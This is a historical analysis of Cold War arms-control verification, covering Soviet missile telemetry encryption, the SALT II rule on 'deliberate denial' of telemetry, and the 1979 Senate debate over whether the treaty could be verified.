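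If Soviet engineers replaced the ballast with fuel, the missile would reach a higher speed before burnout and fly farther. Laird's article suggested that it could then reach intercontinental range. The SS-20 also used the first two stages of an ICBM, the SS-16. Anyone who suspected the Soviet Union of building a disguised ICBM would have badly wanted the weight data.

The State Department disagreed about the danger. It judged that the SS-20 could reach the Aleutians and western Alaska from its likely bases, but not the 48 contiguous states. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union had modified the missile, and it expected to detect the long-range flight tests that a modified version would need. Range is relatively easy to observe from outside, since radar can track a missile to impact even if every telemetry channel is encoded. But this did not resolve the question of ballast, because a missile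 that has never flown its full range may still be able to, and telemetry was much more useful than radar for judging that.

SALT I did not cover the SS-20. The Interim Agreement limited fixed ICBM launchers, and the United States had failed to get a ban on mobile ones. It had unilaterally stated that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but that statement did not address testing.

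The strength of the early encryption is also unclear. In Laird's account, American analysts could read the encoded data after some delay, which is hard to reconcile with the one-time code that Robinson's official described in 1979. The Soviet Union may have changed its method by then, or "decoding" may have meant working out an unfamiliar signal format rather than breaking a cipher. Graybeal told the senators that Laird's December article had "stretched the facts considerably," but he was talking about its charges of Soviet cheating in general and did not mention the SS-20's telemetry.

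By 1979 American officials were also worried about a Soviet data capsule, which they called a "tape bucket." As Robinson describes it, the missile drops a stage and then ejects the capsule, which contains a tape of that part of the flight. The capsule opens a parachute and homes on a beacon. The reentry vehicles carry the data from the last part of the flight and parachute into the target area. The officials thought the Soviet Union might already have tried the system on an ICBM.

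### Did the United States complain?

The two governments had created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to handle questions about compliance, so it was the obvious place for a complaint. It first met in Geneva in the spring of 1973 and then at least twice a year. Its meetings were private, and neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. On the American side, the president decided which questions to raise. The United States raised its first questions at a special session in early 1975.

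Accounts differ on whether the United States ever raised encryption in the commission. Robinson reports that it did, and that the Soviet Union then stopped encrypting until it encoded an SS-18 test in December 1978. A press report on the SS-18 tests also refers to earlier complaints in its headline, *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*.

The official record, however, suggests that the United States had not raised telemetry in the commission. Graybeal gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a list of the eight issues that the United States had raised, and telemetry was not among them. The State Department's report covers encoding in a separate section on charges from the press, which opens by discussing activities that the United States had examined but not raised with the Soviet Union. Graybeal also said that SALT II would probably require the commission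 to discuss telemetry, and he called this one of its most "sensitive and dangerous" areas. Those remarks would be odd if the commission had already dealt with the problem.

The two versions may be compatible. One of the eight issues was "concealment measures" in general. The State Department had seen Soviet concealment of strategic weapons programs increase substantially during 1974. It raised its concern with the Soviet side and concluded by early 1975 that the pattern was no longer expanding. If encoded telemetry was part of that pattern, American officials could have complained about it without naming it, and the Soviet response would look much like the pause that Robinson describes. The complaint may instead have come up in the SALT II talks, where concealment was already under discussion. American negotiators first used those talks in 1977 to object to a large net that the Soviet Union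 had stretched over a test silo. The Soviet side replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the net, but removed it anyway.

Robinson's story of a complaint followed by a pause is plausible, but it relies on unnamed officials' accounts of secret meetings. The official list is better evidence of what the United States formally raised with the commission than of whether anyone mentioned the subject at all, especially since American negotiators at the time had orders not to.

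### The forbidden word

For several years, under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the US government barred its SALT negotiators from saying "telemetry" to their Soviet counterparts. The Washington Post reports that the ban was meant to protect secret intelligence capabilities. The negotiators therefore had to press for tighter limits on "deliberate concealment measures" without mentioning telemetry. The ban ended when a Soviet negotiator used the word himself.

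Officials had a real secret to protect, but banning the word "telemetry" went further than this required. Graybeal warned the senators that any discussion of telemetry was a "slippery slope" toward revealing which channels the United States needed. He thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. The Soviet Union, however, had watched American ships and aircraft gather near Kamchatka for years, and its negotiator evidently already knew that the United States was listening. Officials could have acknowledged the monitoring and still kept the details of individual channels secret.

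In May 1972 the United States issued a statement about how the rule on concealment applied to submarines being fitted out or berthed, but because of the silence about telemetry, it issued no similar statement on test data. Although such a statement would not have bound the Soviet Union, Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor on the commission, told the senators that Soviet officials paid attention to these statements and took care to describe their own conduct in terms consistent with them. Without one, the United States had no public record of believing that the rule covered test data. It also had no agreed description of Soviet practice in 1972, which became a handicap when American officials later maintained, according to Robinson, that neither side could conceal more than it had when it signed SALT I. By the time the delegations could discuss telemetry openly, the Soviet Union had already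 begun to encode it.

Graybeal defended the vague wording, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had been "smart" not to define concealment too closely, particularly for telemetry. A precise rule shows the other side what to design around and leaves less room to object when it does. His example was the SA-5, a Soviet air defense system. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing such systems "in an ABM mode" without defining the phrase. The United States had tried to help by stating that air defense radars could still be used as range instruments. When it objected to the use of an SA-5 radar during missile tests, Soviet officials quoted the statement back.

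Yet Graybeal also told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter counted with the Soviet Union. The two views are hard to reconcile on telemetry, which the text of SALT I did not mention. General wording only partly succeeded even in the SA-5 case. The Soviet Union stopped the radar activity soon after the United States complained, but according to the Heritage Foundation it had already carried out more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the information it wanted.

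## Negotiating the SALT II rule on encryption, 1977 to 1979

Unlike SALT I, SALT II limited the weight and payload of missiles, so it needed a rule on telemetry. American officials set out to ban every method of hiding telemetry but settled for a rule that allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. The two governments signed the treaty without agreeing on what that exception covered.

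### Limits that depended on telemetry

The 5 percent definition of a new type depended on telemetry more than any other limit did. SALT II compared later ICBMs with those that had flown by May 1, 1979. A missile could count as new for being lighter as well as heavier, unless it was lighter only because it carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, with or without a matching cut in propellant. The treaty gave no figures for the launch-weight or throw-weight of existing missiles, so each side had to estimate the other's original values as well as any change from them.

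In the earlier worked example, a 10 percent error in the propellant estimate put the throw-weight of 3,500 kilograms off by about 500 kilograms, nearly three times the treaty's 5 percent margin. The vehicle's weight at ignition was easier to estimate, but its error was also 10 percent, twice the margin. With errors this large, nobody could enforce the rule by estimating the weight of a single missile.

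Comparing two missiles is easier. Suppose engineers build a second version of the missile in the example, with the same tanks and empty stage but a throw-weight of 3,780 kilograms, 8 percent more. An analyst who underestimates the propellant by 10 percent will get 3,000 kilograms for the old version and about 3,250 for the new one. Both figures are about 500 kilograms too low, but the calculated increase is 8.4 percent, which is close to the true increase and clearly over the limit. If the analyst overestimates the propellant by 10 percent, the calculated increase is 7.7 percent.

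The errors nearly cancel because the analyst has a readable acceleration record from both flights. If the testing state encodes one record and radar cannot replace it, the analyst must compare a reasonable estimate with a rough guess. New tanks would also introduce new errors. The 5 percent rule was therefore less absurd than the error on a single missile suggests, but it worked best when the testing state left the same channels open on every flight.

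The treaty also set minimum weights for the reentry vehicles on existing ICBMs. A missile with several reentry vehicles could not fly with any lighter than the lightest its type had already carried. If a missile had a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. If the missile had no such device, its reentry vehicle had to weigh at least as much as the lightest one on any of that side's MIRVed ICBMs. The half-weight rule guarded against a side flying a missile with one small warhead and later using the large spare throw-weight to add more. It became important in the 1980s, in the dispute over the Soviet SS-25.

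Checking the half-weight rule requires measuring both the reentry vehicle's weight and the missile's throw-weight. In the example, the reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 1,750 kilograms. But an analyst who knows only that the throw-weight is between 3,000 and 4,000 kilograms can say only that the minimum is between 1,500 and 2,000. A reentry vehicle of 1,600 kilograms would break the rule, but the analyst could not prove it, even with a perfect measurement of the vehicle's weight from how it slowed in the atmosphere.

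The negotiators allowed the one permitted new type more variation early on. Its weights and dimensions could differ by up to 10 percent among the last twelve of its first 25 launches, or among the last twelve before deployment if that came sooner. After that, the 5 percent limit applied. Observers therefore needed readable data from a long series of tests. For submarine missiles, the treaty capped weight and the number of reentry vehicles but had no 5 percent rule, so a state could encode more of their telemetry without hiding anything the treaty limited.

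### Positions in Washington and Moscow

The United States' first position was to seek a ban on "all forms of telemetry denial," including encapsulation. The White House's Special Coordination Committee decided on this in the summer of 1977, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1977). President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, presented the agenda. Those present included Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Paul Warnke, who headed both the arms control agency and the SALT delegation. The summary records no objection to the goal.

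Only the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, reserved judgment on whether to put the proposal to the Soviet side at that time. The summary does not include his reason. He may have wanted to protect the secrecy of the receivers, many of which he was responsible for. The same concern had led the government to forbid its negotiators to mention telemetry at all. Turner later became the main advocate of the ban, arguing that without it the United States could not be confident that the Soviet Union was complying. The two positions were consistent, because he needed the data but also had reason to avoid revealing to Moscow how much he needed it.

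The officials differed more over how hard to press in general. Warnke thought the Soviet negotiators in Geneva had been reasonable and the American ones much less forthcoming, and he wanted this corrected. Vance regarded SALT as the centerpiece of relations with Moscow. On concealment, officials disagreed about whether the large net over a Soviet test silo was a SALT I matter. Brzezinski pointed out that they could raise it in both the SALT I and SALT II talks without settling that question.

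The Joint Chiefs wanted the strictest rule. Their representative on the delegation, General Edward Rowny, summed up the American demand as "No encryption, period" in an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalls cabling his views to the Chiefs during the December 1978 bargaining. He says they tried to stop a series of concessions and the White House overruled them on most.

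A complete ban on encryption would have been easy to apply. Any encoded channel would have been a violation, whatever it carried, and the United States could have complained without revealing which measurement it had lost. However, the ban would also have made the Soviet Union broadcast guidance data in readable form, although SALT II did not limit accuracy. The 1977 committee planned to propose a "highly restrictive" definition of a new type of missile that would have counted changes in guidance systems, making guidance data relevant to compliance. The final definition covered only stages, dimensions, weights and propellant.

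Soviet negotiators began by claiming that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance (1978) noted on December 22 that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had still not withdrawn this claim. The claim was reasonable for SALT I but very hard to defend for a treaty that limited launch-weight and throw-weight.

Soviet officials had also complained since the 1950s that Western governments used verification as a cover for espionage. Vance's reports from Geneva do not record Gromyko making that argument about telemetry, but it would have had some merit, since no promise could keep American analysts from using the data for espionage as well as verification.

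### The SS-18 tests and the Geneva talks

On July 29, 1978, the Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest ICBM, which Robinson describes as the most serious threat to the American Minuteman force. The SS-18 would also set the treaty's ceiling on ICBM size, since the treaty prohibited any ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest already deployed. The treaty compared later missiles with those tested before May 1979, so encrypting a 1978 test could also obscure the baseline for those comparisons.

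The July test casts doubt on Robinson's account of a Soviet pause lasting until December. American negotiators tried that fall to get Moscow to accept a ban on such encoding but failed, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a February 1979 press report.

Vance and Gromyko discussed the question in Geneva from December 21 to 23, along with cruise missiles, unarmed drones and the expiry date of the treaty's protocol. By the second day they had nearly agreed on the principle. Vance understood that Gromyko had accepted a ban on denying telemetry when the denial impeded verification, and replied that the American wording already expressed this. Gromyko said that the Soviet wording, which depended on the word "provided," also created an obligation. The Standing Consultative Commission could consider any disputes about it.

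The remaining difference was larger than it looked, because if telemetry was irrelevant to verification, hiding it could never impede verification, and Gromyko would have accepted an obligation that prohibited nothing. Vance recognized this. He wrote that Gromyko had "not yet expressly acknowledged" that denying telemetry could impede verification, and said he would seek that acknowledgment.

The next day Vance tried to get it with an example. The atmosphere had soured, and most of the three-hour session was one-on-one, without interpreters. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, reported that he read out the relevant paragraph of his instructions and said that the practice of July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Gromyko also reaffirmed that he accepted the modified language and said he would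 recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership.

By pointing to a flight that both sides knew about, Vance could show what the United States objected to without listing the channels it used. He got only silence in response, and his is the only account of it. An American lawyer could later cite that silence as evidence of what the words meant, and a Soviet lawyer could reply that Gromyko had agreed only to the text. Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time," though most of the difficulties it described concerned drones and cruise missiles. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reports that when reporters asked how far apart the two sides were, Gromyko held his hands about a foot apart and called the gap "medium."

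On December 21, the first day of the talks, the Soviet Union had encrypted another SS-18 test. Neither of Vance's two reports mentions it, so he may not have known. Test ranges plan launches well ahead, and the military officers who chose the encoding may not have considered Gromyko's schedule, so the test may not have been the act of defiance it appeared to be. It still weakened the value of Gromyko's silence two days later, because Soviet practice had not changed since July.

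An aide critical of SALT II helped leak news of the December test in Washington. Newspaper reports differed on what Vance had achieved. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* said that the Soviets had accepted the American position on encoding, while *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* called the new provision ambiguous, a description the final wording supports.

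In early 1979 the administration sent Moscow a note citing the July 29 and December 21 tests. Officials told the press that the December firing had jeopardized their ability to verify the coming treaty and complicated the effort to finish it. The note put the American interpretation on record more firmly than Vance's remark in a private session. It also revealed to Soviet engineers that the encoding on those two flights had hidden data the United States wanted.

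### From Geneva to Vienna

On April 11, American negotiators proposed more technical limits. Each reentry vehicle on the permitted new type would have to weigh at least 4 percent of the missile's throw-weight, and the missile's characteristics could vary by no more than 10 percent over its last ten test flights. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1979) complained that these proposals, like an earlier one on simulated releases of reentry vehicles, made "no practical sense" and served the unilateral interests of the United States. He wrote that each side had developed its own technical practices over many years.

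His letter does not mention encryption, but the new limits directly affected it. The wording under discussion protected telemetry needed to verify the treaty's provisions from encryption, so each new limit on weight or performance could bring more channels under protection. This gave American negotiators a reason to add limits they would otherwise hardly have wanted, and Soviet negotiators a reason to resist. The Soviet Union accepted some of them. The treaty includes the rule on simulated releases and a 10 percent spread, measured over twelve flights instead of ten, but not the 4 percent minimum.

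Carter raised encryption with Brezhnev in Vienna on June 18, 1979, the day they signed the treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1979), Carter said that the United States did not encrypt its own test data and that the Soviet Union could freely monitor American tests over the ocean. He added that until recently the Soviet Union had encrypted data only from the SS-20, which SALT did not cover, but that in the last few months its encryption of data from strategic missiles had caused "great concern."

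Although Carter was pressing a grievance, his remarks suggest that the Air Force had either dropped its 1972 plan to encrypt American tests or never carried it out. They also make it less likely that the United States had complained in the Standing Consultative Commission about encrypted ICBM tests under SALT I, because by his account there had been no such tests.

Carter then raised the related problem of the stations the United States had lost in Iran. He wanted to replace part of their coverage by flying aircraft over Turkey, and asked only that Moscow let the Turkish government know it would not object. An interpreter handed Brezhnev a typed page from a stack of talking points. Reading from it, Brezhnev said that the two sides had agreed from the beginning to rely on national technical means, and that the United States now seemed to want to add cooperative measures. He said the Soviet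 position on flights near its borders would stay the same even if Washington offered Soviet aircraft similar flights from Cuba. When Carter pressed, Brezhnev agreed to think about it further.

Brezhnev said nothing about encryption. This was not necessarily evasion, since Carter's only request had been about the flights. The two leaders signed the treaty that day without having discussed which kinds of encoding it prohibited.

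### What the rule permits and forbids

The rule is the Second Common Understanding to Article XV, one of a set of explanatory statements that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty. It begins by leaving each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information," expressly including encryption. A state that encrypts a channel is therefore presumed to comply until someone shows that an exception applies. This reverses the American position of 1977, under which encryption itself would have been a violation.

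The exception refers to paragraph 3 of Article XV, which repeats the SALT I prohibition on deliberate concealment. Another common understanding confirms that this paragraph covers provisions associated with testing. These two statements closed the gap that had made it difficult to complain about encoded data under SALT I.

The exception forbids "deliberate denial of telemetric information." Encryption is only an example, introduced by "such as," so low-power transmission, narrow beams and encapsulation could also count. Encapsulation is arguably in a weaker legal position than encryption, because the opening permission covers methods of transmitting data and a capsule transmits nothing. But the text does not require a state to measure or broadcast any particular data. If engineers leave a flow meter off a missile, an observer loses the same data as if they had encrypted its channel, and it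 is unclear whether the omission counts as denial.

The word "deliberate" causes another difficulty. An agreed statement defines concealment measures as those a state carries out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede" verification, which requires an intent to obstruct verification, not just an intent to encrypt. A state could say that it encoded the channel to protect a military secret and that any effect on verification was incidental. The negotiators avoided this problem for silo shelters, about which the Soviet Union had complained for years, by prohibiting any shelter over an ICBM silo that impedes verification, whatever its purpose. In the telemetry rule, they kept the word "deliberate" and also required that the encryption impede verification.

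The rule forbids denial of telemetry only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty's provisions. Data on accuracy can therefore stay secret, but data on fuel flow probably cannot if the observer needs it to estimate a weight. The text does not list the protected measurements or define "impedes," which could mean making a check impossible or only making it harder. Suppose that American analysts could estimate a throw-weight to within 14 percent before the Soviet Union encoded a channel, and to within 20 percent afterward. They would have lost information, but a Soviet lawyer could point out that neither estimate was good enough to check a single missile against a 5 percent limit.

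Whether encoding impedes verification also depends on the observer's other instruments. Encoding a measurement may not impede verification if radar also supplies it, but may begin to do so if the observer loses a radar or a listening post. The Iranian revolution could therefore have turned a permitted Soviet practice into a forbidden one, and Soviet engineers would have had no sure way of knowing.

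The rule does not say who decides whether a particular use of encryption violates it. In practice, the testing state decides first, when it chooses which channels to encode, and the observing state makes its own judgment after the flight. Either can take the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission. Under Article XVII, the Commission can "consider" questions about compliance, including cases in which a state impedes verification unintentionally, and can receive information "on a voluntary basis." It has no power under the treaty to order a state to hand over data or to rule that a violation has occurred. A dissatisfied government could take the drastic step of withdrawing over a few encoded channels, but only by giving six months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

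### The Catch-22 objection

Rowny called the December 1978 compromise a "Catch 22." By his account, Soviet negotiators promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but then refused to include the provisions the United States wanted, which made the promise "meaningless."

Rowny was right that the encryption rule could protect only telemetry relevant to the treaty's other limits, and the fate of the 1977 proposal on guidance shows how much this mattered. But he overstates when he says that the Soviet side would not put any provisions into the agreement. The treaty contained several limits that telemetry helped to check, and the Soviet Union accepted some of them after Rowny's December defeat, despite Brezhnev's complaints. Rowny was speaking years later about a treaty he had considered resigning over.

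Under the rule, an observer can object only if the hidden data was needed to check the treaty, but might not know whether it was needed until after seeing it. Suppose the Soviet Union encrypts 20 of 50 channels on a test. It has complied if all 20 carry guidance data but may have broken the rule if one carries fuel flow, and the recordings can look the same in both cases.

The compromise's negotiators could reply that the United States would notice damage to verification without reading the encoded channels. An analyst who has followed the SS-18 for years knows roughly which measurements its engineers transmit and what they usually look like. If fuel flow disappears from the readable channels and the range of possible throw-weights doubles, verification has suffered, whatever else the encoded channels contain. The United States could then raise the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission,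 where Gromyko had said such disputes could go.

This answer works well for a familiar missile, and it explains why Vance could name the July test with confidence. The 5 percent rule was meant to catch new missiles, but the answer is weaker for their first flights, because the analyst has no earlier recordings to compare and cannot say which channels are missing. The answer also assumes a sudden loss of telemetry. If the testing state encrypted one more channel each year, the estimates would get worse so slowly that no single test would support a convincing complaint.

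Even a clear loss of telemetry would have been awkward to prove, because American officials could hardly explain it without revealing which channels they had been using. The Soviet commissioner could answer that the encoded channels contained only guidance data. To check this, the American commissioner would need the key, which the treaty did not require the Soviet Union to provide.

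## The Senate debate on verification in 1979

Under SALT II's encryption rule, the United States had to judge from outside whether Soviet encoding had damaged verification. In early 1979, a few months before the treaty was signed, the Iranian revolution closed two of the listening posts the United States would have used to make that judgment. The Senate then had to decide how much uncertainty about Soviet missiles the country could accept.

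### The loss of the Iranian stations

The two CIA stations in northern Iran had recorded the later part of powered flight on tests from Tyuratam, and analysts used the recordings to calculate the missiles' weights. The stations also gave warning of tests, and Daniel Graham, in the speech that Robinson reported, said they had kept a 24-hour watch and could alert satellites, or get aircraft out of Alaska in time for the end of the flight. Their closure therefore also weakened coverage near Kamchatka, where the flights ended.

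The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, acknowledged that the loss of the Iran posts had impaired American monitoring, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*. A former CIA official wrote in a letter to an Illinois newspaper, reprinted in *Press Clippings July 1979* (1979), that the stations had been important because they were only 600 miles from Tyuratam, but that their data was "not essential."

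Two Ohio State University researchers, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, explained how both views could be right. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper written for a mock Senate hearing, they argued that checking a treaty takes less information than military intelligence does, because only some features of a missile matter to the treaty. Radars could still track a test, infrared satellites could detect the exhaust, and ships near the target could estimate the weight of a reentry vehicle. This argument is good for range or the number of warheads, but weaker for launch-weight and throw-weight, which the Iranian recordings had helped analysts estimate.

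The administration's preferred stopgap was the U-2 spy plane, fitted with new antennas. It first planned to fly the planes from Pakistan, but the United States had just cut off aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment program. An official told Robinson that the plane's antennas were much less sensitive than a ground station's and that crews would need to know well in advance that a test was coming. Graham called the idea a "fraud" because the planes could not stay in the air around the clock or carry the tons of equipment that had been in Iran.

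The planes would have had a better view than Graham suggested. The eastern tip of Turkey is roughly 1,700 kilometers from Tyuratam, so a U-2 flying there at 21 kilometers would have a direct line of sight to any missile above about 110 kilometers. The Iranian stations had picked missiles up at roughly 85 and 140 kilometers, so a U-2's view would be about as good as theirs while it was in the air. A ground station in the same place would have no line of sight until the missile reached about 230 kilometers, when most of the powered flight would probably be over. Graham added, in *The Key SALT Issue*, that the Caucasus Mountains would block signals from the early stages of flight.

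Moscow would not accept U-2 flights along the Turkish border, and Turkey did not consent to another monitoring method that the administration proposed. Satellites could still collect telemetry, but Graham said that new ones could not fill the gap until the end of the treaty period. By the early 1980s the United States had a replacement in China, where the two governments were running joint listening posts in the western region of Xinjiang. Like the other substitutes, these posts could not make encoded channels readable.

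### What counted as adequate

A Senate staff member told Robinson that President Carter considered the treaty "adequately" but not "totally" verifiable. In this view, the United States would discover any violation large enough to endanger it before the Soviet Union could complete it, and smaller violations would not matter. Milburn and Watman similarly defined verification as adequate if it made "the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation."

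They supported this with a calculation. A secret weapons program has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the program would escape detection about 6 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but a government that hid one stage well might hide the others by the same methods. It also applies to secret weapons, whereas the dispute over telemetry was mostly about missiles that the Soviet Union tested in plain view but whose weight was uncertain.

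Milburn and Watman conceded that the Soviet Union might be able to deploy 100 extra ICBMs of an existing type without being caught, a little over 4 percent of the 2,250 launchers and bombers the treaty would allow. By their standard, the treaty could survive such cheating because 100 extra missiles would not change the strategic balance much.

Graybeal, the former American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the meaning of "adequate" verification depended on what one thought was needed to deter a Soviet attack. Someone who believed a small surviving force would be enough could accept large uncertainties, while someone who already doubted that American forces could survive would want to check every provision. Senators therefore often disagreed about verification because they disagreed about nuclear strategy.

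Critics wanted to be able to detect and prove a breach of any limit in the treaty. Graham accused the administration of redefining verification in the manner of Orwell's "newspeak." Senator Howard Baker said in *The Key SALT Issue* that he saw no legitimate way to call the treaty verifiable.

The critics' best-known figures concerned the 5 percent rule on new types of missile. Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, wrote that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator, asked how anyone could verify a 5 percent change from a starting point known only to within 10 percent.

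The treaty did not limit volume, so a missile could grow by 5 percent in both length and diameter, and thus by almost 16 percent in volume, and stay within the limits on size. But the treaty did limit launch-weight, and because volume determines how much propellant a missile can hold, a 10 percent error in volume produces an error of about 10 percent in launch-weight. Humphrey was therefore right about measurements of a single missile, but much of the error would cancel out in a comparison of two similar missiles with the same readable channels, as in the earlier throw-weight example.

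Humphrey also pointed out that the United States took about two years to question the size of the SS-19, at a time when Soviet encryption was not yet widespread. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts could not determine the missile's volume precisely until some time after the first test in April 1973, but Graybeal said that officials had also spent time debating how to approach the problem. Deployment had begun by the time the United States raised the matter in early 1975. The delay casts doubt on the administration's own standard, which depended on finding violations in time to respond.

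The SS-19 also caused difficulty because SALT II divided light from heavy ICBMs by that missile's launch-weight and throw-weight, but the two sides had not agreed on what those weights were. Senator John Glenn noted that the United States had stated figures of 90,000 and 3,600 kilograms without getting a Soviet reply. McCrory explained that the United States would apply these limits to its own new missile and had not presented them as the SS-19's weights. If a later Soviet missile seemed too heavy, American officials would have no agreed number to cite.

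The administration could concede all this and still call the treaty adequate, since a few hundred kilograms of extra throw-weight would hardly change the strategic balance. But this implied that the United States might be unable to enforce the 5 percent rule near its limit. The rule could still restrain Soviet designers, because they did not know how accurately the Americans could measure their missiles, so even a slight violation was risky.

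### The record under SALT I

Graybeal and Buchheim testified in secret on September 25, 1979, and the committee published a censored transcript in November. Graybeal said he knew of only one clear Soviet violation, which was procedural. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union could put more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers, and the agreed procedures allowed four months to finish dismantling them. In early 1976 it was late with 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted this before the United States could complain. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than SALT I permitted.

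He also described an American miscount of Soviet submarine launchers, which American satellites could photograph. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to report that it was six launchers over the 740 mark. The Soviet Union reported 23, and American intelligence then confirmed the higher figure. The CIA had warned that one more submarine might have left for sea trials. There was no violation, because the Soviet Union had already begun to dismantle 34 older launchers.

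The testimony was reassuring about how the two sides handled disputes, but it said little about telemetry. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position. However, his list of the questions it had raised did not include telemetry, and an argument about encoded channels would have put more of those sources at risk.

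Glenn worried that an administration that had worked so hard to sell the treaty would be reluctant to report violations. Graybeal disagreed, saying that an unresolved question would "fester" and undermine the agreement. Glenn also objected that officials were treating Soviet silence about American statements as consent. Graybeal supported him on this point, saying, "Silence does not mean agreement." By that standard, Gromyko's failure to contradict Vance about the July 1978 missile test was very weak evidence of Soviet agreement.

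### The committees' findings

Some senators had become less worried about verification by late July. Joseph Biden had called it "the cutting issue" in Time's *Spies in the Sky*, but *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that he now thought the treaty verifiable. So did Barry Goldwater, who still planned to vote against it. Sam Nunn's support depended on higher military spending. The administration might therefore persuade senators that the treaty was verifiable and still not get enough votes.

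In October 1979, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor*, which concluded that, "under current Soviet practices," the United States could monitor most numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Confidence was high to moderate for most limits on weapons' characteristics and low for some provisions, which the public version did not identify. The ratings covered the uncertainty of the measurements but not its military significance, so they could not settle whether verification was adequate.

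In *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a statement issued on October 5, the White House nevertheless claimed that the findings justified calling the treaty adequately verifiable. Mohr's earlier article, *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (1979), is closer to the report's text. It cited Senate sources who said the report reached no firm conclusion on the question.

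Several of the committee's public findings bear on telemetry, although none mentions it. The committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment. It warned that the treaty permitted measures "short of 'deliberate concealment'" that could impede monitoring, and that several such changes together could make it much harder to check the characteristics of weapons. More encryption would fit this description. But the committee found that the treaty improved American monitoring overall, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked. This was a good reply to General Rowny's complaint that the encryption rule was a "Catch 22," since even a rule with a disputed exception gave the United States more grounds for objection than no rule.

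The committee also noted that the treaty did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means. According to Marsh, Senator John Warner said that the Soviet Union did not count listening posts in foreign countries among them. If so, it could deny that encoding violated the treaty when the only receivers affected were in a third country.

In the Foreign Relations Committee, Glenn considered a reservation asking both sides to stop encrypting telemetry voluntarily. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States might encrypt whatever information the Soviet Union encrypted. This would have been a weak threat, since Moscow needed telemetry less than Washington did. Glenn also proposed advance notice of every missile test, which would have been more useful because it would have given aircraft and ships some of the warning that the Iranian stations had provided.

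The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 6 in November to recommend the treaty. Its report to the full Senate, *Salt II Treaty* (1979), included supplemental and minority views.

### Tape capsules and the word "denial"

The Soviet "tape bucket," which would return test data by parachute instead of by radio, was one change that could reduce American confidence in verification. Robinson wrote in April 1979 that the draft treaty did not specifically rule it out and that it could make verification impossible.

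The final treaty did not mention capsules either, but its ban on "deliberate denial" of telemetry covered more than encryption. The State Department's July 1979 summary of the rule also referred to denying information. A Soviet lawyer could have argued that telemetry means measurements sent by radio, so a tape that stays on the missile until it is dropped contains no telemetry to deny. That argument would be hard to accept for a missile that had broadcast the same measurements on earlier flights, but stronger for a new missile that had not. The better reading is that the treaty prohibited capsules that withheld data needed to check a limit, and allowed them for guidance data and other matters outside the treaty.

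Robinson's claim that capsules could make verification impossible goes too far, since radars and infrared sensors would still observe the flight. Soviet engineers also had a practical reason to keep broadcasting telemetry, because if they relied on a capsule and it was lost or the missile exploded, they would have no record of the flight, perhaps one they most needed to understand.

### A treaty without legal force

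The treaty's supporters were still preparing for a vote in December. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) predicted that the full Senate would almost certainly attach a declaration by Senator George McGovern on future arms reductions to its approval. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, and the full Senate never voted on the treaty.

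The United States promised to observe SALT II while ratification was pending, which Humphrey thought irresponsible. He wrote that the Soviet Union had twice publicly denied any legal duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose before ratification, and he took this as an announcement that it would not comply. His conclusion does not follow, because a government can deny that a treaty binds it and still keep to the limits as a matter of policy, as both governments said they would.

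The encryption rule therefore became a political commitment that either government could abandon without withdrawing from a treaty. The SALT I Interim Agreement had expired in October 1977, although both sides continued to observe it. The only ban on concealment still legally in force was the one in the ABM Treaty, which applied to limits on missile defenses.

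## Soviet encryption and the charges of cheating, 1980 to 1986

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tested three new long-range missiles and encrypted much of their telemetry. Both governments had promised to observe SALT II, so its rule against encryption that impeded verification still applied as a political commitment. In January 1984 President Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule, and in 1986 he abandoned the treaty's limits.

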